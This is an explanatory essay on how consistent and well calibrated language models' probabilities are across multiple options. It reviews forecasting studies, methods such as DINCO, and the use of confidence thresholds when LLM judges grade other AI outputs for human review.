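When a language model chooses from a list, a softmax can make the probabilities of the options sum to 1. If the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, nothing forces those probabilities to be consistent. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that hasn't learned when the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan was born. Asked about each year separately, it might give 60% to 1980 and 60% to 1990, although at most one can be right. Systems that forecast events with language models have the same problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that they query the model about each event separately and have no mechanism for keeping the answers consistent.

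If exactly one of K answers is right, the probabilities a model gives them separately should add up to 1, for an average of 1/K. If they add up to a larger number S, their average is too high by (S − 1)/K, an error that is detectable even when nobody knows the right answer. A total of exactly 1 proves much less, because a model can put 0.9 on a wrong answer and 0.1 on the right one.

The number of options strongly affects this error. Suppose a model is biased toward agreement and assigns a probability of 0.8 to every answer, right or wrong.

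| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the ratings | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Share of the answers that are right | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average rating minus share right | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The model behaves the same way in every column, but the error more than doubles between two options and ten. An analyst who counted only the answer the model would have picked would compare 0.8 with the model's accuracy and might find no error.

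### Support theory

Psychologists found this pattern in people long before researchers looked for it in language models. When people judge several rival possibilities one by one, their probabilities usually sum to more than 1, and the sum grows with the number of possibilities. With only two possibilities, the sum is about 1.

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain these results. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and

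judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

The theory also assumes that a vague description, such as "someone else", brings less to mind than a list of the people it covers. Suppose three suspects each have a support of 1, but "someone else" has only 1.5 instead of 2. Each suspect then gets a probability of 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4, and the three probabilities sum to 1.2. With only two suspects, the alternative to each is one named person, so each gets 0.5 and the total is 1. If a question about one of the three suspects names the other two, and their combined support rises to 2, the first suspect's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.33.

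### The same totals from random error

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, object that this explanation covers long lists but not pairs, so Tversky and Koehler had to assume separately that the two probabilities in a pair sum to 1. Costello and Watts's model produces both results from random error in memory alone.

Suppose someone estimates how often an event happens by going through past occasions and counting those on which it did. P is the true share, and the person misreads each occasion with probability d. On average, the count includes a share 1 − d of the occasions when the event happened and, by mistake, a share d of those when it didn't:

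average estimate = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

The error pulls every estimate towards 0.5. If n answers exclude one another and cover every possibility, their true probabilities sum to 1, and adding up the n estimates gives

average total = (1 − 2d) + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d

With d = 0.1, the totals are as follows.

| | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
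| Average estimate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Total of the estimates | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The true probabilities of two answers average 0.5, so an error that pulls each stated probability toward 0.5 adds as much to the less likely answer as it subtracts from the other. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, a forecaster with this error might state 0.66 and 0.34, which are both wrong but still sum to 1. Checking whether yes/no pairs sum to 1 can therefore miss an error that would nearly double the total for ten answers.

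However, this kind of error doesn't make the most likely answer look too likely. Suppose one of ten answers has a true probability of 0.6 and the other nine share the remaining 0.4 equally. With d = 0.1, the forecaster gives the most likely answer 0.58 instead of 0.6, and each of the others 0.14 instead of 0.04. The probabilities add up to 1.8, yet the forecaster is slightly underconfident in the most likely answer.

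Costello and Watts tested their model with combinations of judgements in which the errors should cancel. For any events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The combination adds two of the four estimates and subtracts the other two. Each estimate gains d on average, so these biases should cancel and the combination should still average zero. In two experiments, the average from people's answers was very close to zero. Costello and Watts argue that if people relied on rules of thumb with separate biases, there would be no reason for those biases to cancel.

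### Testing language models against the rules of probability

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, put similar tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events set in 2025, half about English weather and half about politics and society, and asked for the probability of each event and combination separately. Combinations with equal numbers of plus and minus signs should average zero under the noise model, and those with one extra plus sign should average d. For example,

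P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

is zero in probability theory but d in the noise model. With two extra plus signs, the deviation should double. The models' answers followed this human pattern, and the larger model in each family deviated less.

The pattern doesn't reveal what causes it. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would produce it too, since that is the noise model with d = 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths prefer another explanation, the Bayesian Sampler, in which the forecaster draws N mental samples of an event and combines them with a prior belief centred on 0.5. If β is the strength of that prior, the average estimate is

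(N × P + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

This is the noise model's formula with d = β ÷ (N + 2β). With eight samples (N = 8) and β = 1, d is 0.1. Both models predict the same averages, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish between the two.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed almost exactly to 1. Under the noise model, however, passing that test doesn't show that a model's probabilities for three or more options will also sum to 1, so Li and colleagues used three labels in their own experiment. For each of 160 short texts with exactly one correct label, they asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not.

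Jev, the commercial decision model that returns a probability for each option, gave the three labels probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average. Noise with d = 0.14 would explain that total, but the probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should then have summed to 1.00, and they summed to 1.05 on average. A bias of about 0.03 towards "yes" on every question, combined with a d of about 0.06, would reproduce both totals. Support theory correctly predicts that the three labels sum to more than 1, but it also predicts that naming the other two labels instead of writing "not X" would raise their probability, which did not happen.

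Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, made the opposite error. When Li and colleagues read the probability of "yes" from the first token of its answer, the probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to only 0.74 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model answered "no" to both. When the model wrote its probabilities as text, the average sum was 1.05. The same model can therefore appear biased toward "yes" or toward "no", depending on how researchers measure its confidence.

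*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how inconsistent a forecaster's probabilities are by the largest guaranteed profit, per dollar staked, that someone could make by betting against them. Such a profit is possible when the probabilities contradict one another, and gamblers call this a Dutch book. The measure also equals the smallest limit on how far each probability may move that still allows all of them to be made consistent.

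Researchers asked 15 models how the price of an unnamed stock would move the next day. They divided all possible returns into four ranges and asked about each of the 14 events those ranges can form, in separate sessions. In one case, a model gave 0.400 to a small fall, 0.383 to a small rise and 0.817 to "one or the other". The two parts sum to 0.783, so the model gave the whole too much probability relative to its parts. A bettor who used these probabilities as prices, and split a dollar of payouts evenly between bets on the two parts and a bet against the whole, would be sure to make about one cent.

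The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers consistent would therefore mean moving some of them by about 20 percentage points. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

Questions that linked more events made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. Some increase in the guaranteed profit was likely anyway, because adding questions can never lower it, but Andrews and Sarkar found the same tendency when they kept the number of questions fixed. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more consistent, while adding a news headline made them less consistent. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the inconsistency tenfold.

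### Rating four options as one's own answer

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports much larger totals than the noise model can explain. The researchers took four-option questions from MMLU and had six open models rate every option in turn, with the option presented either as the model's own answer or as part of the user's message. The models gave their confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

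| | Presented as the model's answer | Presented by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the four options | 198% to 315% | 135% to 243% |
| Average per option | 50% to 79% | 34% to 61% |
| Share of options that are right | 25% | 25% |

Each range spans the model averages for the three ways of asking. Random error alone can't raise the total for four answers above 200%, because even at d = 0.5 each estimate averages only 50%. Totals above 200% therefore require a bias towards "yes", whoever supplied the answer.

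Presenting the option as the model's own answer raised confidence by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. On the verbal scale, the increase was 46 points for Qwen3-30B but only 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points, depending on the method. The effect also appeared on questions with no listed options, so it doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format.

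In the multiple-choice test, the researchers wrote all four options into the model's side of the conversation, so at least three of them were answers the model would not have picked. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of attribution and doesn't quite measure a model's confidence in an answer it worked out itself. The ECE figures also cover all four options instead of only the top one, so they aren't comparable with most other ECE figures. Simply moving the answer into the user's message and then asking for a rating lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, although the totals across the four options stayed above 100%.

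Asking for several estimates of the same claim also changes the ratings. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared a single probability with the weighted average of five estimates, using everyday statements and 15 model configurations. The five-estimate format cut the share of answers at the extremes of the scale by 7 to 39 percentage points. The statements had no known true probabilities, so it is unclear whether the less extreme answers were better calibrated.

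### DINCO: correcting a rating with its rivals

A model's high rating of an answer deserves less trust if the model also rates rival answers highly. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used this idea in DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence), a method in which the model writes the wrong options itself.

1. The model answers the question.
2. It produces several rival answers. If token probabilities are available, the software searches for the answers the model is most likely to write. Otherwise it asks for a list.
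3. The model rates each answer in a separate prompt, without seeing the others.
4. A small language model compares the answers in pairs. A rival counts for less if it repeats another rival or doesn't contradict the main answer.
5. The software adds up the main rating and the weighted ratings of the rivals. If the total is above 1, it divides the main rating by the total.
6. It averages the result with agreement, the share of fresh samples that give the main answer.

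Suppose a model rates its answer at 0.9 and three rivals at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The last rival is a paraphrase of the main answer, so it gets no weight. The remaining ratings add up to 2.0, and dividing 0.9 by that total lowers the main rating to 0.45. If three of five fresh samples give the main answer, agreement is 0.6, and averaging the two gives a final confidence of about 0.53. If the model had rated the rivals near zero, the 0.9 would have stayed almost unchanged in step 5.

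Dividing by the total assumes that the model inflates the ratings of all the rival answers by the same factor. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this inflation to suggestibility, meaning that when a model knows little about a topic, reading a claim makes the model more inclined to accept it. They checked this with Qwen3-8B, which rated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The total was higher on average when the model's main answer was wrong, but it was also above 1 for many questions the model got right.

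If the inflation comes from noise instead, division is the wrong correction. In the earlier example of ten answers, noise lowered the favourite from 0.60 to 0.58 and raised the total to 1.8. Dividing 0.58 by 1.8 would give 0.32, which is far too low, while subtracting d and rescaling would recover the original 0.60. DINCO should therefore help most with models that answer "yes" too readily, which seem to be common.

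The table compares the ECE of four methods on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The single rating is P(True), and the normalised rating stops after step 5.

| Model and questions | Single rating | Agreement | Normalised rating | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
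| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

Normalising reduced the ECE of the single rating for every model, and adding agreement reduced it further for all but the smallest. Normalising and agreement work well together because writing an answer and judging one often give different results. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. DINCO also cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.433 to 0.076 on individual claims in written biographies.

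Asking for ten guesses and their probabilities in a single prompt was less reliable. It lowered GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.547 to 0.338 but raised Qwen3-8B's from 0.240 to 0.341. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that a model can use simple arithmetic to make the probabilities in a single list add up, which hides contradictions that would appear if it rated each guess separately.

DINCO depends heavily on step 4, the check for overlapping answers. Without it, the ECE of Qwen3-8B's normalised rating rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than with no correction. The number of rivals can also matter. If a model rates its answer at 0.9 and every rival at 0.3, the normalised rating is 0.38 with five distinct rivals and 0.13 with twenty. K, which an examiner chooses in a multiple-choice test, is therefore a setting of the method here.

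The results were also weaker without token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. For GPT-4.1, this version had an ECE of 0.161, still better than agreement's 0.220, but its AUROC was only 0.605, compared with 0.750 for agreement. Counting matching samples was therefore a better way to pick out the most trustworthy answers. The full method takes 32% more computation than agreement with the same number of model calls, but even with 100 samples, agreement gave Qwen3-8B worse calibration than DINCO did.

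### Turning sampled answers into a multiple-choice question

Putting rival answers back on one list also makes them compete for probability. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and makes each group an option in a multiple-choice question, along with "None of the above." It then reads the probability the model gives to the letter of its original answer. All the letters share one softmax, so their probabilities can't total more than 1.

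Here the model's own uncertainty determines K. The question lists each distinct answer the model sampled plus "None of the above", so it has two options if all the samples agree and six if they give five different answers.

Both the sampling and the grouping improved the results. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, the full method had an AUROC of 0.940. The AUROC was 0.890 without rival answers and 0.874 when every sample became a separate option, because equivalent answers then split the probability. The method had a lower Brier score than P(True) in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, and it performed well with as few as two extra samples.

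On TriviaQA, the multiple-choice version had Brier scores of 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for DINCO. But the two papers used different models, and Brier scores also depend on how often a model is right, so these figures can't show which method is better. The multiple-choice version always needs token probabilities, whereas DINCO can run without them. It also has the same problems as other lists of options, such as sensitivity to their order and too little probability for "None of the above". Cao and colleagues suggest that further calibration, which they did not apply, might help.

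### Forecasts of yes/no events

Forecasting is a good test of probabilities because nobody can look up the answer in advance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on real events. The 300 test questions were settled in October and November 2025, 40% of them as "yes". Nel reports that every model was overconfident, especially GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, which was the worst, and concludes that reasoning harms calibration.

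Much of that difference probably comes from models misunderstanding the prompt, which asked them to answer "yes" or "no" and then give their confidence that the answer is "yes". A model that answers "no" should therefore normally give a number below 50.

| Model | Answered "no" | Gave a number below 50 | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 |
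| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50, so it evidently reported confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes". Scoring "no, 95% sure" as a 95% chance of "yes" counts a confident correct answer as a confident error. If its numbers are read as confidence in its answers, they average 80%, while its accuracy is 65%. It is then still overconfident by about 15 points, but far less than an ECE of 0.395 suggests. Three of the other models seem to have made the same mistake on many questions, so the table is not good evidence that reasoning made calibration worse.

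Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its result is the most informative. It was overconfident at both ends of the scale. Events it gave an average probability of 95% happened 70% of the time, and those it gave 5% happened 19% of the time, though these groups contain only 20 and 36 questions, respectively. Its Brier score was 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 that a constant forecast of 40% would get.

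Other studies of yes/no forecasts mostly report accuracy. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models recent news and questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score, 0.135, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.274, worse than always answering 50%. Training matters as well as size, and can by itself make two forecasters differ in calibration on the same yes/no questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained forecasters with five scoring rules, each of which rewards honest probabilities in theory. The model trained on log loss had the lowest calibration error, while the one trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier score.

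### Forecasts with several outcomes

Prediction markets often split an event with many outcomes into separate yes/no questions, such as one for each candidate in an election. This changes the scores even if the forecaster knows nothing. In a ten-candidate race, a forecaster who gives everyone a 10% chance is calibrated, and answering "no" for every candidate is right nine times out of ten. The Brier score also improves, as it does for guessing from a longer list when the score is divided by the number of options. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares its models' forecasts on 3,000 yes/no questions with a forecast based only on how often events happen.

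Splitting can also reverse the apparent direction of an error. Suppose noise with d = 0.1 raises each of ten candidates' probabilities from 10% to 18%. The forecaster now gives every candidate too much probability, and the total is 1.8. But the forecaster answers "no" to each question with 82% confidence, and "no" is right 90% of the time. Measured by confidence in the chosen answer, the forecaster is underconfident by 8 percentage points.

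*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) excludes such markets because they would distort its analysis of calibration. Lu kept questions that split a number into ranges, such as inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. The models did worse on economics than on politics, and Lu suggests that this splitting and the models' difficulty with numbers may be reasons.

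Studies that keep a question's outcomes together differ in how they ask for probabilities and score them. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) requires the probabilities to sum to 1, while the prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) requires only that each be between 0 and 1. *WorldReasoner* (2026) scores only the confidence in the chosen outcome. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) averages the squared errors over all the parts of a question.

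These scoring choices affect the result considerably. Suppose a model gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first happens. The squared error is 0.25 for the first outcome alone, 0.13 averaged over all three and 0.38 summed. A fair test of whether forecasters become more overconfident with more outcomes would have to use the same scoring throughout. Preferably, it would also use the same events, asking about each one both as a list of outcomes and as separate yes/no questions.

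Making separate, contradictory forecasts consistent doesn't guarantee that each one improves. Suppose a model gives a party a 30% chance of winning the Senate and a 40% chance of winning both the Senate and the House. At least one number must be wrong, since winning both includes winning the Senate. Changing both to 35% removes the contradiction, but if 30% was right for both events, the Senate forecast has become worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* calls this stealing strength from one forecast to help another, and proposes also using the evidence and reasoning behind each number to make the correction.

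## Relying on model probabilities when overseeing AI systems

Developers use language models to label or grade the outputs of other AI systems, because people can't read them all. The grading model might classify a reply as harmful or harmless, pick the better of two answers, or rate how serious a problem is. The software accepts the label if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes such a system for checking whether answers are correct. When the grading model's confidence is low, the system searches the web for evidence, and if that doesn't settle the question, it flags the answer for human review. The threshold is meant to keep the error rate among accepted labels below a chosen limit.

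The second reviewer can also be a stronger model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev compare pairs of answers and sent its uncertain verdicts to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With a threshold fixed in advance, the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone on 1,610 new pairs, at 41% of the price. GPT-6 Astra reviewed 25% of the pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 65% of those from JudgeBench, a harder test in which one answer is objectively right and the other subtly wrong. Both tests have two options, so the share of cases that need a second review can more than double even when the number of options stays the same.

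### Moving a threshold from two labels to five

Suppose a model labels outputs "severe" or "not severe". Missing a severe case costs 100 and a review costs 20. If the model's confidence in "not severe" is p, accepting that label costs 100 × (1 − p) on average, so it is cheaper to skip the review when

p > 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error) = 0.8

Now suppose the labels are harmless, minor, moderate, serious and severe. With two labels, 1 minus the confidence was the chance of a severe problem, but with five it is the chance that one of the other four labels is right. If the model gives harmless 0.50, minor 0.45 and severe 0.05, its confidence is far below 0.8, although a severe problem is unlikely.

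A team that gets too many reviews might lower the threshold to 0.4, but then too few outputs get reviewed. If the model gives "harmless" 0.40 and each of the other labels 0.15, the output passes even though the other labels add up to a 60% chance of some harm. With the same probabilities, "harmful" would be the top answer if the only options were "harmful" and "harmless".

Adding options can also change the relation between confidence and accuracy. A confidence of 0.8 requires twice as large a lead in logits over four equal alternatives as over one, so fewer labels may reach the threshold even where the model is reliable. The extra options may instead cause mistakes that the confidence doesn't reflect, letting too many errors through. The team has to test the model on labelled cases with all five options to find out which happens.

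Setting a new confidence threshold for each number of options isn't always enough to make a model's accepted answers reliable. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the response that people preferred from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. For each number of candidates, they set a threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. The accepted choices were supposed to match people's at least 81% of the time in at least 90% of the splits. For Qwen2.5-72B on a set of text summaries, the share of splits that reached 81% agreement fell from 82% with 5 candidates to 50% with 20.

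The thresholds failed because higher confidence no longer reliably meant better agreement with people. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared 20 thresholds in pairs. The stricter threshold gave worse agreement in 14% of pairs with 5 candidates and in 34% with 20, while a random order would give about 50%. They attribute this to probability being spread over more candidates, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a calibrated model's confidence would still rank its answers correctly regardless of the number of candidates. The misses were often small. With 10 candidates, average agreement on accepted choices was 80%, just short of the target.

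One remedy is for the software to first make a shortlist long enough to contain people's favourite answer 90% of the time, then accept the model's choice only if that choice is far enough ahead of the others on the shortlist. This method met the target in at least 91% of splits at every list length. However, it used about 1,500 labelled cases for each dataset and list length, and five model calls per case. The 90% is an average over all cases, so if severe outputs are rare, a shortlist of harm labels could meet it while leaving out "severe" in most cases where it was the right label.

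### Which kind of calibration a decision needs

If every wrong label does the same harm, confidence calibration is enough to decide which labels to accept. Usually, though, a wrong "harmless" label does more harm because it lets a dangerous output through, while a wrong "severe" label wastes a reviewer's time. Accepting "harmless" labels therefore requires top-label calibration, which is measured separately for each predicted label. Confidence calibration averages over all labels, so underconfidence on "severe" can cancel out overconfidence on "harmless".

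A rare dangerous label is seldom the model's first choice, so neither of these standards tests the probability it usually gets. Class-wise calibration does.

Weighing several possible harms requires more of the list to be right. In this example, a review costs 20 and always finds the problem.

| | Harmless | Minor | Severe | Expected cost of skipping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if missed | 0 | 5 | 100 | |
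| Model's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| True probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 30.5 |

According to the model's probabilities, skipping the review has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.5, which is less than the review's cost of 20. The true expected cost of skipping it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.5, so a person should review the output. Over 1,000 such outputs, skipping the reviews would cost 10,500 more than doing them, even though the model's confidence in its top label is perfectly calibrated (it gives "harmless" 60% and is right 60% of the time).

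If the model always gave this list, a class-wise test would catch the error, since "severe" gets 0.1 but happens 30% of the time. The test wouldn't catch every costly error, though. In Vaicenavicius and colleagues' example of six lists, the model passes the confidence, top-label and class-wise tests. Let class 1 be severe, class 2 minor and class 3 harmless. The first list gives severe 0.1 and minor 0.3, so skipping the review again seems to cost 11.5. When the model gives this list, each happens 20% of the time, so the true cost is 21. The model's probabilities therefore favor skipping the review, even though that costs 1 more per case than doing it.

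Canonical calibration would prevent such errors, but testing it with a long list of labels takes too many cases. A simpler check is to calculate the expected cost for each labelled case, group cases with similar expected costs, and compare each group's average expected cost with its average actual cost. This tests one number per case, whatever K is. The averages are noisy because severe cases are rare and have high costs. With 100 cases like the one in the table, the measured average would typically be off by about 4.5, which is usually accurate enough to tell 30.5 from 20. Telling 21 from 20 would take thousands of cases. The check has to be repeated if the costs change.

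### How well models know when their verdicts are right

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench's 350 pairs. They measured confidence as the percentage the model stated, as agreement among ten samples and, for some models, as the probability of the option token. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, option token |
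|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Models that were less accurate on the prompt asking for a stated percentage were generally more overconfident. Strict thresholds helped some models much more than others. About 38% of GPT-4.1's verdicts fell in the top or bottom tenth of the confidence scale, presumably nearly all in the top, and 83% of those were right. For Llama-3.3-70B, 43% of verdicts fell in those tenths and only 54% of them were right, so trusting its most confident verdicts would have been little better than flipping a coin.

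Some accuracies are suspiciously low. Mistral-Nemo, for example, was right only 20% of the time, far less often than if it had guessed. The scoring may have counted a verdict as wrong if it changed when the two answers were swapped, or the subtly wrong answers may have misled the model. In the first case, the ECE would overstate how overconfident the model was about each choice.

A judge that really is wrong most of the time can still be useful when K is 2. Li (2026) shows in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because the software can learn to reverse its votes. On RewardBench 2, a panel of 174 scoring models had a log loss of 0.006 after calibration, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate alone. Simple reversal doesn't work with five labels, because knowing that one label is probably wrong still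 leaves four others.

The judges in Tian and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still make confident mistakes. Li, Miao and colleagues found that when GPT-6 Astra compared answers, its confidence was at least 0.9 on 25% to 41% of its errors. For Jev, the range was 12% to 21%.

### From two grades to four, and from 7 points to 100

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of labels on the same material. Four small open models judged whether passages answered search queries, first as relevant or not relevant and then on a four-level scale. The passages came from two public collections that human assessors had already graded from 0 to 3. These are the results for the 2019 collection:

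| Model | Rated too high, 2 labels | Rated too high, 4 labels | Confidence when rightly "relevant" | Confidence when wrongly "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 62% | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 50% | 0.902 | 0.881 |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 54% | 0.939 | 0.932 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21% | 47% | 0.977 | 0.976 |

The confidence figures are for the four-level scale, after the researchers merged its levels into relevant and not relevant. On average, the models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and Gemma was slightly more confident when it was wrong. In the two-label version, average confidence was also above 95% for both right and wrong labels. With differences this small, a confidence threshold can do little to separate right labels from wrong ones.

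Overrating rises with four labels partly because a passage that deserves 0 and gets 1 now counts as overrated. When Yu and colleagues merged the four labels into two, fewer passages were overrated than when the models chose between two labels directly. Asking for more detailed labels and merging them afterwards may therefore reduce overrating. But the merged version counts a "related" passage as not relevant, while a model choosing between two labels might reasonably call it relevant.

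Scales with the same number of points can also give different results. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. They combined three levels of prompt detail with four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with two decimals, and 0 to 100. They converted every rating to the 1-to-7 scale and compared it with the average rating from 10 to 15 people.

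Most judges did well, with an average bias of 0.11 points. But changing the scale alone could shift the toxicity ratings by as much as 0.93 points, mainly because of the −3 to 3 scale, on which the models rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. The 1 to 7 scale also has seven points, so the difference probably comes from the zero in the middle of the −3 to 3 scale, which suggests "neutral". The two finer scales did slightly better, with a typical error of 0.44 points compared with 0.55 for the two coarser ones. The study didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether a finer scale improves calibration.

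A model may not use every point on a scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when it scored replies from 0 to 100, so the two replies tied in 67% of comparisons. On a separate set of pairs, asking it directly which reply was better cut ties from 60% to 4%. In those direct comparisons, its stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for its token probabilities.

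Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested a yes/no task, in which the judges checked 600 answers to very hard questions against the correct answers. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and more detailed prompts hardly changed that. But approvals of wrong answers made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. With about 21 errors in 600, that is roughly 17 wrong answers approved instead of 11. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal if a person reviews only the rejected answers.

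### Letting the model decide when to defer

Developers can let the model decide when to abstain instead of applying a threshold. This works only if the model's decision depends on its confidence and its confidence tracks its accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested the first condition with 1,000 four-option factual questions. They measured each model's option-token probability, corrected by temperature scaling, and then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

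GPT-4o abstained about 12 percentage points less often for each 0.1 increase in its confidence. To test whether confidence causes the decision, the researchers used another model, Gemma 3 27B, and added a pattern associated with high or low confidence to its internal activity while it processed the question. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

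However, deferring didn't improve the answers much. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was 69%, only slightly higher than the 64% it scored when it had to answer all 1,000. It answered 300 questions correctly, down from 637. Adding the fifth option also changed which of the four real answers GPT-4o rated most likely in 18% of cases, although the new prompt also urged caution, which may have contributed.

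The models followed explicit confidence thresholds only loosely. When the prompt told GPT-4o to answer if its confidence was above 46%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a measured confidence of 80%. The fitted formula implies that with an instructed threshold of 80%, the two would be equally likely only at a confidence of about 99%. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tried 20 rewordings. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention rate.

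*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much less willingness to abstain. The researchers told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. Answering is worthwhile when confidence is at least

λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The confidence needed to justify answering is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose to 100, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

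Wang and colleagues then applied the formula outside the models, using the confidence the models had stated. On the hardest test, with penalties of 10 or more, every model's score improved. Scaled for the size of the penalty, the scores had ranged from −0.86 to −0.52 and now ranged from −0.46 to −0.004. A system that always abstained would still have done better, with a score of 0. The formula accounted for the penalties correctly, but the stated confidence it used was too high.

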